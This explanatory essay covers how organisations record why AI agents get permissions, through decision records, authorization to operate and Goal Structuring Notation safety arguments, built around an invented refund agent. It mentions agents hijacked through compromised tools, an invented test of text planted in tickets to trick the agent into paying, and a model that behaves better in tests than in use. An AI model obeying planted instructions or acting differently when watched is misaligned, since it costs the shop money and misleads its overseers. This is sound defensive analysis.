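# Documenting why AI agents are given permissions: safety arguments, decision records and their limits

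## Permissions, reasons and records: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program, driven by an AI model, that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, changing files or making payments. An organisation that uses one has to decide which actions the agent may take, and engineers write that decision into software as a set of permissions. Often, the reasons someone judged the agent safe enough to have a permission are recorded only in an old chat thread, or not at all.

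There are two established practices for writing down such reasons. Software teams keep decision records, which are short, dated documents that set out what the team decided, who decided it, why, and which alternatives they rejected. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Neither practice was developed for AI agents, and it is still unclear how far they can help people inspect and challenge the reasons for an agent's permissions.

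### What a permission contains

A permission is a rule that lets a named agent take a stated kind of action within stated limits. For example, an online shop might let a customer-support agent read complaints, look up orders, and issue refunds of up to $100 each without approval. The payment gateway, the service that moves the shop's money, might cap the agent's refunds at $5,000 a day. A component like the gateway, which blocks actions the rules do not permit, is called an enforcement point.

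Written out in full, the permission covers an action (issuing a refund) and a resource (the shop's payment account). It sets limits ($100 a refund, $5,000 a day) and specifies when a person must approve first (anything above $100). It also needs a duration and a rule on delegation, which is whether the agent may hand the job to another agent. These last two are easy to leave blank. Debbie Bucci and other contributors discuss both in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. They call a grant with no end date a standing grant, and argue that such grants pile up and outlive the conditions that justified them. They would let an agent pass on all the authority it holds but never more. They do not recommend banning delegation outright, because people then share credentials instead.

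The limits also restrict how much the shop can lose. Fifty refunds of $100 exhaust the daily cap, so an agent that goes wrong, or that a fraudster learns to manipulate, can cost the shop at most $5,000 in a day, or $35,000 in a week if nobody checks.

An agent usually holds several permissions. Its authority is everything it may currently do, including the limits, the required approvals and any right to delegate. Its authority ceiling is the most that the responsible person or organisation has said it may ever do. For example, the shop's finance director might rule that the support agent may never refund more than $250, while its current authority covers refunds up to $100.

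### Capability, authority and justification

People often confuse what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do, and what it can justifiably be permitted to do. Capability depends on the model, the tools and the credentials. Suppose the $100 limit exists only in the agent's written instructions and the gateway checks only the daily total. The agent can then issue a $400 refund even though it isn't permitted to.

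The name of a permission setting is a poor guide to what an agent can do and whether it needs a reviewer. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, three coding agents could bring about under 13 different settings. OpenCode's "Plan" setting restricts ordinary file editing and its "Build" setting does not, yet both reached the same 537 outcomes, because the restriction covered one way of making a change and left others open. Switching OpenAI's Codex to "Full Access" increased the number of outcomes the system could reach only from 597 to 599, but the share that the agent could bring about without a reviewer rose from 53% to 100%.

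A gap in justification is the harder of the two to detect, because testing the software will not reveal it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose owners tested and approved it under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe disruption then breaks those assumptions. The agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials have not changed, so it is still able and permitted to trade, but the evidence for permitting it relied on market conditions that no longer hold. Shajari proposes that an agent's authority should depend on the evidence supporting it, and so be reduced in such a case.

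Shajari also argues that the gap matters more with agents than with staff. An employee with the formal right to issue a refund may hold back because the request looks odd, or because a mistake would hurt their standing. Supervision, professional duty and the fear of losing a job make it tolerable to give people more authority than anyone has carefully justified. An agent has no career to protect, and an organisation cannot assume it will show the same restraint. This contrast can be overstated, since models do decline some requests, but no organisation would want to rely on those refusals to enforce a refund limit.

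### Four kinds of document

Organisations can keep four kinds of document about a permission, and each answers a different question.

| Document | Contents | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The rules now in force | $100 a refund without approval, $5,000 a day |
| Log | What happened, action by action | The gateway accepted a $62 refund at 14:02 |
| Decision record | Who decided, when, why, and what they rejected | The head of support chose $100 over $50 and $250, with her reasons |
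| Safety argument | The reasoning from the evidence to the claim of acceptable safety | Why the test results and refund history are enough to support $100 |

The safety argument is the part of a safety case that links the evidence to the conclusion. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in a standard language called Goal Structuring Notation. It is easy to confuse with the decision record. For example, "we chose $100 because our main competitor did" may be an honest, dated and complete record of the reason for a limit, but it contains no argument that the limit is safe.

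Now suppose the shop has only the configuration and the log, and both are perfect. A new head of support asks why the limit is $100. The configuration shows the same figure that the gateway enforces. The log lists 4,000 refunds, none above $100, and no daily total above $5,000. She can't find the reason for the limit in either record. An engineer may have typed a round number for a trial and forgotten it. Someone may have copied the limit that applies to newly hired staff, or an analyst may have noticed that most orders cost less than $100.

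Her next decision depends on which of these is true. If the limit was copied from the one for new staff, it was based on a person who handles perhaps thirty complaints a day with a supervisor nearby, and that reasoning does not apply to a program that works all night. If it was based on order prices, it needs to be reviewed when prices rise. If it was a placeholder, nothing has ever supported it. She cannot tell whether $150 would be reckless or $100 was already too much, and more logging of the same kind will not help her find out.

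Bucci and the other contributors to the Decentralized Identity Foundation draft find the same gap in the standards for digital credentials. A credential encodes what its holder may do, but not why or whether the purpose still exists, so a token can keep passing every check after the job it was issued for has ended.

Audit logs can also look normal during an attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. Its owners give it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluate those permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. Every entry in the audit log carries the trusted agent's identity, so the log appears legitimate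 and the attack takes longer to detect.

### Inspectable and contestable

Writing down the reasons for a decision makes it inspectable, meaning that people who did not make it can read the reasons and the evidence. A decision is contestable, which is a stronger property, when those people also have a way to object and can get it changed.

The shop could achieve one without the other. Suppose it posts the whole safety argument for the $100 limit on its internal website. A support worker reads that the argument assumes one account per customer, but she knows from daily work that some customers have five. Her objection is valid, but the page has no owner and no address for comments, so the manager who could lower the limit never hears it.

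People may also be able to change a permission without seeing the reasons for it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and 21 published designs for permission systems. The commercial agents let users revise their permissions over time, which the published designs largely overlook. Some of these agents appeared to pass actions to an AI reviewer that offered users little transparency or control. Users of those agents can switch a permission off, which is useful, but the permission is not contestable because users cannot dispute the reasoning that let a particular action through.

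### Where safety cases come from

The United Kingdom first formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In the 1970s, a British committee on safety and health at work argued more generally against relying on fixed rules. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, summarise its two complaints. Rules that prescribed particular precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking, so they missed chances to reduce risk. Lawmaking was also so slow that rules were often out of date before they took effect or soon after. Regulators therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks, choose suitable controls, pay for independent audits, and repeat the process as operations and technology changed. The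 safety case documents the hazards, the controls and the reasons for thinking the controls adequate. The approach later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways and defence, and since 2024 to the most capable AI models. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Both complaints apply fairly directly to agents. A rule that no support agent may refund more than $100 would be simple to follow, but nobody would have to ask whether $100 suits a particular shop. The rule would also need revising to keep up with products whose behaviour changes several times a year.

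### How agents get their permissions now

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. Red Hat, a software company, calls this impersonation, in which the agent takes on the user's identity and all their permissions. If the refund agent ran under the support manager's login, it could do whatever the manager can, and the log would show the manager issuing the refunds. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and receives limited permissions. In Red Hat's demonstration, the agent gets only the permissions that it and the user share. A user with access to finance and administration documents, working through an agent cleared for finance and engineering, can reach only the finance documents. Each step of the delegation can also be traced, but the trace records only who asked whom, not why the permission was granted.

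Other agents run on service accounts, which are made for programs and often have a key that stays valid for months or years. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two specialists at the US standards agency, says that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, but that such a key proves nothing about who is using it and that people leave keys in configuration files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a scenario similar to that of the refund agent. A firm gives a support-ticket agent broad access at start-up, and the system keeps relying on those first authorisation decisions. An attacker compromises one third-party component and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

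*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, gives some figures on how common these habits are. It found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity (respondents could report more than one arrangement). Asked how they typically determine an agent's access, 25% pointed to predefined rules or automation logic and 23% to the permissions of the person making the request. Only 18% based it on permissions belonging to the agent itself, and another 16% were unsure. While 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, most of those agreed only "somewhat".

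Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the opinion answers deserve some caution. The answers about which accounts agents use are harder to slant. In a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organisations keep a real-time register of their agents. The rest may not know which agents are running, so it is hard to see how they could document the reasons for every agent's permissions.

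Another method is the approval prompt, where the agent stops and asks a person to allow its next action. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. In practice people stop looking at the prompts, which weakens what is in principle the most careful method. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Because most of those requests are probably harmless, Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on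 their own code and may have cared less than usual, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This is perhaps because a plan, unlike a single command, gives them something to disagree with.

An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for most individual and team plans. This appears to improve safety, but it also means that for many routine actions, no person makes a decision.

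Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission prompts from AI agents. Practitioners weigh the scope and risk of the action, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent, and where it is running. A click on "allow" records none of these reasons. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue, and to keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what the user intended.

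Most of the detailed evidence is about coding tools, and the broader surveys record what security staff believe about their own organisations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists as future work a study of how organisations handle agent permissions and how far they depart from their intended policy.

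## Decision records: who granted the permission and why

With a decision record, the shop's new head of support would have known why the refund limit was $100. The practice comes mainly from software teams, which write records to preserve the reasons for a design, and US government agencies, which write them so that a named official takes responsibility for the risk of running a computer system. A record for an agent's permission has to explain why it was granted and name the person who takes responsibility for the risk.

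### Architecture decision records

The software architect Michael Nygard set out the best-known format for decision records in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, a 2011 post for the software consultancy Cognitect. He began with a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision and no explanation for it. The newcomer can either accept the decision blindly or reverse it blindly. Accepting it is fine if circumstances have not changed, but a team that inherits too many unexplained decisions becomes afraid to change anything. Reversing it may break something the decision was protecting. The head of support faces the same choice when she considers raising the limit to $150.

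Nygard's record has a title and four parts. The context describes the pressures on the decision, including political ones, in neutral language. The decision is in full sentences that begin "We will". The status is "proposed", "accepted" or "superseded". The consequences include unwelcome ones. The record is one or two pages long, because nobody reads or updates long documents. Teams write records only for decisions that significantly affect a project. They number the records, never reuse a number, and keep the old record when they reverse a decision. Keeping old records is essential for permissions. If the shop raises its refund limit in June, anyone investigating a refund from March needs the reasons that applied then.

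The original evidence that this helps is thin. After only a few months of using the records on the consultancy's own projects, six to ten developers had joined those projects, and all of them said they appreciated the context. The idea spread anyway, and according to van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard, the 2011 international standard for describing software architecture incorporated the concept of architecture decisions. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests that short decision records are worth considering outside software too.

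Nygard coined the name, but researchers had been trying for decades to capture "design rationale", the reasoning behind a design. *Design Rationale* (Horner and Atwood, 2006) traces one line of this work to the design theorist Horst Rittel. He held that planning problems have no definitive formulation or test of success, so people who see a problem differently will arrive at different solutions. He therefore treated design as a form of argument and developed the Issue Based Information System (IBIS) to structure it. Participants write down an issue, the positions on it, and the arguments for and against each position.

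An IBIS record preserves the losing arguments, while Nygard's format has no separate place for them. This is a weakness when recording permission decisions, because the next manager may well propose an option that the last one rejected.

### Authorization to operate

US federal agencies need a senior official's written approval, called an authorization to operate, before they run an information system. This approval is part of the process in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually known as SP 800-37. Tenable's *Security Authorization*, a security company's copy of an older edition of the rule, describes the approval as a management decision "to explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation, to individuals and to the nation. The official who signs must be a federal employee and must either control the system's budget or be responsible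 for the work it supports. Contractors who build and test a system therefore cannot accept its risk.

Before deciding, the official receives an authorization package. It documents how well the security controls did in assessment, according to *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F*, an earlier draft of SP 800-37 that the security non-profit OWASP copied for review. The package normally also lists known weaknesses, with dates for fixing them. The official then either refuses or signs knowing which risks remain.

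The signature covers only what lies inside the "authorization boundary". According to NIST training slides, this boundary determines what counts as part of the system and how far the official's accountability extends. Drawing it around an AI agent takes some thought because the parts may come from different places. The refund agent might use a model from one supplier, a gateway from another, and a customer database that a different team maintains. If the finance director signs for "the refund agent", it is unclear whether she has accepted the risk that the supplier changes the model.

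An authorization also has to be reconsidered at some point. A guide by Rise8, a software company, distinguishes reviews triggered by time from reviews triggered by particular events. Events are harder to define. In a 2009 comment on the OWASP copy, the reviewer Dan Philpott objected that the draft's definition of a significant change, any change with "the potential to affect the security state" of a system, covers almost anything anyone does on a computer. Another comment was that agencies may call no change significant, or put off upgrades, to avoid the work of reauthorization. An agent's owners would face the same temptation. If the record lists only major changes as grounds for reopening the decision, they could call a new model version a "minor update", so it is safer to name the events.

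### A record for the refund agent

A record for an agent's permission can include the reasons for granting it and, following IBIS, the rejected alternatives, as in software design. It can also include the remaining risk, the person who accepted it, an expiry date, and the events that reopen the decision, as in government security. The record needs the exact version of the agent and its model too, because test results for one version may not hold for the next.

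People are most likely to be vague when filling in the risk field. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, addresses this with a register that links each of an agent's capabilities to a risk and an example scenario. For a medical agent with access to patient records, the scenario is that it leaks identifiable data while summarising a case. In the refund example, "fraud" would be too general, but a tester could try "one customer claims for the same lost parcel from five accounts". The sample register has no column for who considered a risk acceptable or why, so it can inform a decision record but not replace one.

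Here is a record for the refund agent. The shop is invented, and so are all the figures.

| Field | Entry (record 14, 1 September 2026, accepted) |
|---|---|
| Action and limits | Issue refunds of up to $100 each without approval. The gateway caps the total at $5,000 a day. |
| Agent and model version | Support agent 2.3, on the supplier's May 2026 model |
| Reasons | Customers wait two days for small refunds, and 82% of refund requests are for $100 or less. |
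| Alternatives rejected | $50, because staff would still handle 45% of requests. $250, because 20 wrong refunds could use up the daily cap, compared with 50 at $100. |
| Evidence relied on | A six-week trial in which staff approved every refund. They overruled the agent on 18 of 1,200 (1.5%). |
| Risk accepted | About three wrong refunds a week, averaging $40, or $120 in all. At worst, $5,000 a day until someone notices. |
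| Who accepted it | The finance director, on the proposal of the head of support |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027 |
| Events that reopen it | A new model version, a new tool, a change to the gateway cap, or more than 3% wrong refunds in a monthly sample |

The head of support proposes the permission because her team gains from it, and the finance director accepts the risk because she is responsible for the money. If one person did both, nobody with a reason to object would have to read the record.

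The rejected alternatives also show the effect of raising the per-refund limit, which the configuration does not. The worst daily loss is $5,000 whether the limit is $50, $100 or $250, because the gateway stops payments once they reach that daily cap. With a higher limit, fewer mistakes are enough to reach it. A manager who wants to raise the limit to $150 can see that she should ask how many mistakes it would take, and that 34 refunds would exhaust the cap.

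Some new systems collect a different kind of evidence while an agent runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that every decision to allow or block an action produce a tamper-evident record, including the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority. Such records would show on whose behalf the agent issued a refund, but like the gateway's log, they would not show why the limit is $100.

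### Why people don't write them

Horner and Atwood ask why many more papers describe systems for recording design rationale than describe successes with them. Part of their answer comes from the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin, who warned that shared software runs into trouble when one group does the work and another gets the benefit. The Design Rationale Group (2010) at MIT makes the same point about designers, who already know why they built something as they did and so gain little from writing it down. The group also noticed that designers are often delighted to explain their choices to each other in conversation, so the obstacle seems to be having to write them down.

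Making records quicker to write only shifts work to the reader. Free text takes less effort to write than a structured form, but it is harder to search, and the reader has to work out what is missing.

People leave some reasons out of a record by accident, because they write it weeks later and have forgotten what they considered, or because they are experts who cannot easily put into words what they know from practice. Horner and Atwood also describe deliberate omissions, by designers who leave out reasons that someone could use against them and by people who don't document their workarounds because they were not supposed to be using them. The recorded reasons are therefore likely to be tidier than the real ones. A head of support who set a $100 limit because a competitor did, and because her director wanted the backlog gone by Friday, may write that it "reflects industry practice and customer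 need". Horner and Atwood warn that a partial record can do harm by leading readers to wrong conclusions.

Writers also fail to guess what readers will want to know. Horner and Atwood cite a study by Laurent Karsenty, who found that questions about the reasons for a design were by far the most common kind in design evaluation meetings. The written rationale answered only 41% of them.

Smartphone apps provide some direct evidence of what happens when giving a reason for a permission is optional. An Android app must ask before using the camera or the user's location, and its developer may add an explanation. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) ran thousands of popular apps automatically and collected 2,569 permission requests, of which only 16% came with an explanation. In about half of those explanations, developers said only that the app needed the permission,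 for example "to function properly".

Authorization to operate gives teams a direct incentive to write records, because a team cannot run a system until the paperwork exists. An organization could copy this by having its engineers refuse to configure any permission that lacks a record number. This would probably produce more records, but it is less clear that the reasons in them would be any better, because a team that only needs a number can still write something as vague as "to function properly".

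### Whether a stated reason makes people look harder

One argument for writing down reasons is that readers will object to bad ones. Researchers have tested a similar idea with smartphone permissions, and the results are discouraging.

In an experiment presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2014, Joshua Tan and colleagues showed 772 smartphone users requests for six kinds of resource, such as location, some with a developer's explanation and some without. According to Berke and Johnson's summary in *Approximate vs Precise* (2026), users granted more requests when an explanation was present, regardless of its content. The explanations appear to have reassured people without informing them. *Managing Personal Privacy*, a later paper on the same subject, also reports that displaying a purpose made approval more likely.

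Berke and Johnson then ran their own, larger experiment with 2,579 Android users in the United States. Each participant saw location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. The requests gave no reason, a detailed reason, an empty reason ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or a reason that mentioned advertising. The reasons had no detectable effect. A wallpaper app has no obvious need for a user's location, yet 40.9% of participants refused it when it gave no reason, 43.9% when it gave the empty reason, and 42.1% when it mentioned advertising.

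Most participants probably did not take in the reasons. At the end, only 32% could identify the one the ride-sharing app had just given. But inattention does not fully explain the result, because Berke and Johnson still found no effect when they repeated the analysis on only the people who answered correctly. *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, which also reports the experiment, adds that reasons could improve people's opinion of the phone platform, as long as they did not mention advertising. Developers surveyed for that paper worried that apps would give dishonest reasons.

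The wording of an explanation can affect how people respond to a permission request, and not always for the better. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested differently worded explanations on 960 people. Naming the specific feature that needed the permission made participants feel better informed but did not significantly change how often they approved. A promise that the app would not misuse the permission raised the odds of approval by 43%, although the app offered no proof. Participants also felt better informed when a sentence referred them to the privacy policy "for more information" but told them nothing about the request.

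These studies disagree about whether explanations raise approval. In a 2021 experiment with 473 participants, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues found that explanations did, as Tan and colleagues had. Berke and Johnson found no effect. None of the studies found that people reliably refused when the reason was weak.

These results don't apply directly to a finance director reading a decision record. The participants made quick choices about imaginary apps and couldn't check what they read, whereas she has the trial results, more time, and her own budget at stake. The experiments also tested only readers, but a decision record may be valuable partly because its writer has to find a reason and may discover that there isn't a good one. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a completed "reasons" field as a sign that somebody examined the reasons.

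### Approval fatigue

The evidence on AI agents is similar. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly every permission prompt, as did the paid testers who saw a dangerous command. Many users also bypass the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything in practice, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. About 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

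Each of those rules is in effect a standing grant, with no recorded reason.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. When an automated reviewer decided, 2.4% did. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use because all the sessions had been flagged, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated reviewer. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that frequent human approval is safer.

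One response is to ask people for fewer decisions and give them more information for each. The finance director decides once about a class of refunds, with the alternatives and the trial results in front of her, and the gateway applies her decision to each payment. This works only while such decisions are rare. If she has to sign forty records a week, she may well start treating them the way coding testers treat prompts, which is a good reason to follow Nygard and write records only for significant decisions.

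### What a complete record leaves open

The refund agent's record is complete, but even if every entry is honest, the permission might still be unsafe. The main evidence is that staff overruled the agent on 18 of 1,200 refunds, which is recorded as an error rate of 1.5%. But staff were approving refunds one after another for six weeks, and people stop looking in that situation. Suppose they caught only 13.6% of the wrong refunds, the same rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. The agent would then have made about 132 mistakes, an error rate of 11%, and the expected loss would be about $880 a week instead of $120.

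Support staff may be much more careful than that. Readers can't tell from the record, because it has no field for why the trial is a fair measure of the agent's accuracy. The record also omits why results from a trial in which people checked every refund should hold when nobody checks them, and why 1.5% would be low enough. The finance director may have had answers when she signed, but a decision record lists the evidence and the conclusion, so she could fill in every field without writing down the reasoning that connects them.

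## Safety arguments and how Goal Structuring Notation sets them out

A safety argument supplies the reasoning that the refund agent's decision record leaves out. It begins with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. People can write such arguments in prose, but reviewers often struggle to understand a long one well enough to judge it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the argument as a diagram of claims, evidence and the connections between them. Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. Volunteers now maintain it, and its third version is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

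### The elements and their connections

GSN has six main elements and a mark for unfinished work.

| Element | Shape | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | "The gateway blocks refunds over the limits" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller goals support a larger one | "Argument over each way of losing money" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The report of a gateway test |
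| Context | Box with rounded ends | Background or definitions that readers need | The shop's refund policy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author relies on without supporting it | "Future tickets resemble past ones" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a goal or strategy | Why the argument covers weekly losses |
| Undeveloped mark | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | None; it shows that the author has not yet supported the element | A goal about fraud before anyone has run the fraud tests |

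"Solution" is a confusing name, since it means evidence and not a remedy.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "Supported by" arrows have solid heads and run from a goal to the smaller goals or evidence beneath it, sometimes through a strategy. "In context of" arrows have hollow heads and run from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

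If "supported by" arrows run from G1 to G2 and G3, the author is asserting that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. A reviewer can therefore accept both G2 and G3 and still reject the step to G1. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, so an author who attaches "tickets in English" to the top goal limits the whole argument to English tickets. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

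Authors often put a statement in the wrong kind of element. In one of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's examples, an author claims a low failure rate and adds, as context, that no single fault can disable several parts at once. That statement looks like harmless background in a context box, but it should be an assumption, marked with the letter A so that readers know nothing supports it.

Engineers also disagree about what a context box means. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, discusses three readings that Patrick Graydon of NASA distinguished. A box containing "control system definition" could define a term, add information, or claim that the system in operation matches its definition. In an argument about the refund agent, one reader may think "support agent 2.3" records which version the testers used, while another may think it claims that version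 2.3 is now running. If the shop updates the agent, the box becomes false only on the second reading.

### Building an argument in six steps

The usual method comes from Tim Kelly's doctoral research at York. The standard illustrates it with a fictional industrial press.

1. Identify the goal. Here it is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant".
2. State the basis for the goal. The author adds context that identifies the press design, how people operate it, and the plant. "Acceptably safe" needs no definition yet, because the rest of the argument will give it one.
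3. Choose a strategy. The author uses two, which are to address every identified operating hazard and to show compliance with every applicable standard and regulation.
4. State the basis for the strategy. "Every identified hazard" means little without a list of hazards, so the author attaches one. If readers might doubt the approach, the author also adds a justification.
5. Carry out the strategy. Each hazard on the list becomes a new goal, for example that the risk of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands is low enough. The author then goes back to the first step for each new goal.
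6. Attach evidence once a goal is narrow enough. An inspection report supports the claim that the press design provides adequate protection.

Authors who know a system well tend to jump from the top goal almost straight to the evidence, leaving out the intermediate goals that would show their reasoning. In the press example, an author might support "acceptably safe" with the fact that a safety cage surrounds the drive belts. Readers then can't tell which hazard the cage deals with or whether there are other hazards.

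Each goal should contain one claim, because a reviewer who accepts only half of a double claim has no way to record that. The Safety-Critical Systems Club also lists words that mean almost nothing until the author defines them, including "appropriate", "normal" and "timely". Nobody could test the goal "The agent handles refunds appropriately", for example, without a definition of "appropriately".

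If the evidence falls short at the last step and no more is available, the author has to weaken the lowest claim to fit the evidence, then work back up and check every claim that depended on it. For example, if the shop's fraud testers wrote only in English, the goal about fraud must be narrowed to English tickets, and the top goal is no longer supported unless staff handle the tickets in other languages.

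An author can also start from the evidence and ask what each item shows. A shop that has already run a six-week trial would probably be tempted to do this. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends this approach only to experienced authors and warns them not to bend evidence to fit goals that it does not directly support.

### Claims, Arguments and Evidence

The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a notation from the consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that people can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Rushby considers the two notations similar apart from their shapes, arrow directions and emphasis. CAE puts more weight on explaining why each step holds. GSN lets authors omit a strategy that seems obvious, and Rushby objects that different readers may then imagine different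 ones. CAE also offers "building blocks" for single steps, with the conditions under which each is valid. One of these, substitution, applies a claim established for one system to an equivalent system. A shop makes this step, usually without writing it down, whenever it relies on old test results after a model update. CAE is common in recent work on AI. One example is *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 112 studies and builds reusable templates from them.

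### The refund agent's argument

Suppose the invented shop writes down its reasoning for the $100 limit. Since the trial in record 14, it has run two more tests. Testers replayed 3,000 past tickets on which the agent chose to issue a refund, and compared each refund with the shop's policy. They also planted text in 300 tickets, such as "a manager has already approved this refund", to see whether the agent would pay. Here is the full argument, with indentation in place of arrows.

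- G1. Goal: Unapproved refunds of up to $100 keep losses within what the firm has accepted.
  - C1. Context: The firm has accepted losses of about $120 a week and, at worst, $5,000 a day until someone notices (record 14).
  - C2. Context: The agent is support agent 2.3, on the supplier's May 2026 model.
  - S1. Strategy: Argument over the size of losses, the ways they arise, and how long they last.
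    - J1. Justification: The finance director accepted both a weekly and a daily figure, so the argument needs error rates as well as a cap.
    - A1. Assumption: The agent issues about 200 refunds a week.
    - A2. Assumption: A wrong refund averages $40.
    - G2. Goal: The gateway blocks refunds over the limits.
      - A3. Assumption: The agent has no other way to pay out money.
      - A4. Assumption: The agent is not capable of breaking into the gateway.
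      - Sn1. Solution: Configuration test. The gateway refused an unapproved refund of $101 and a refund that would have taken the day's total over $5,000.
    - G3. Goal: At most 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong.
      - C3. Context: A refund is wrong if the shop's written policy does not allow it.
      - A5. Assumption: Future tickets resemble the replayed ones.
      - Sn2. Solution: Replay of 3,000 tickets, with 15 wrong refunds (0.5%).
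    - G4. Goal: Text planted in tickets obtains a refund in at most 1% of attempts.
      - A6. Assumption: Fraudsters make at most 20 attempts a week.
      - A7. Assumption: Fraudsters use methods like the testers'.
      - Sn3. Solution: Test with 300 planted texts, none of which obtained a refund.
    - G5. Goal: Staff find and reverse wrong refunds within 30 days.
      - A8. Assumption: The shop can recover the money.
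      - Sn4. Solution: Reports of the monthly sample checks.

A short calculation supports the step up to G1. If 1% of 200 refunds are wrong and each wrong refund costs $40, the shop loses $80 a week. If 1% of 20 fraud attempts succeed and each successful attempt obtains the full $100, it loses another $20. The total of $100 is below the $120 that the finance director accepted. G2 limits the worst day to $5,000, and G5 limits how long a run of bad days can last.

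This calculation depends on the number of fraud attempts, which record 14 does not address. G4 limits only the share of attempts that succeed, and a fraudster with a script can send thousands. At 40 attempts a week, the expected loss reaches the accepted $120. At 5,000 a day, a 1% success rate would use up the daily cap. The argument therefore depends heavily on A6, which is unsupported.

Stating A6 lets a fraud analyst object that 20 is far too low, though the argument would have looked stronger without it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats assumptions as temporary where possible. They stand in for evidence early in a project, and testing and analysis should later replace them. The shop could replace A6 with a count of suspicious tickets over a month.

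How strongly 300 failed attempts support a limit of 1% is a statistical question, which the diagram leaves open.

### Four kinds of support

The shop has several kinds of reason to expect small losses, and some depend on trusting the agent. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments about advanced AI into four types. An inability argument is that the system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and a control argument is that the measures around the system prevent it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves well even though it could do serious harm. A deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge the system safe. None of these covers harm that people can undo, presumably because they were written with catastrophes in mind. For an ordinary permission such as refunds, being able to undo the harm matters more than deference, so the four kinds of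 support to consider are that the agent lacks the ability to cause the harm, a limit prevents it, the agent behaves reliably, and the harm can be undone.

Suppose the refund agent is less trustworthy than the shop believes. Perhaps a fraudster has found wording that the testers never tried, or the model behaves better in tests than in use.

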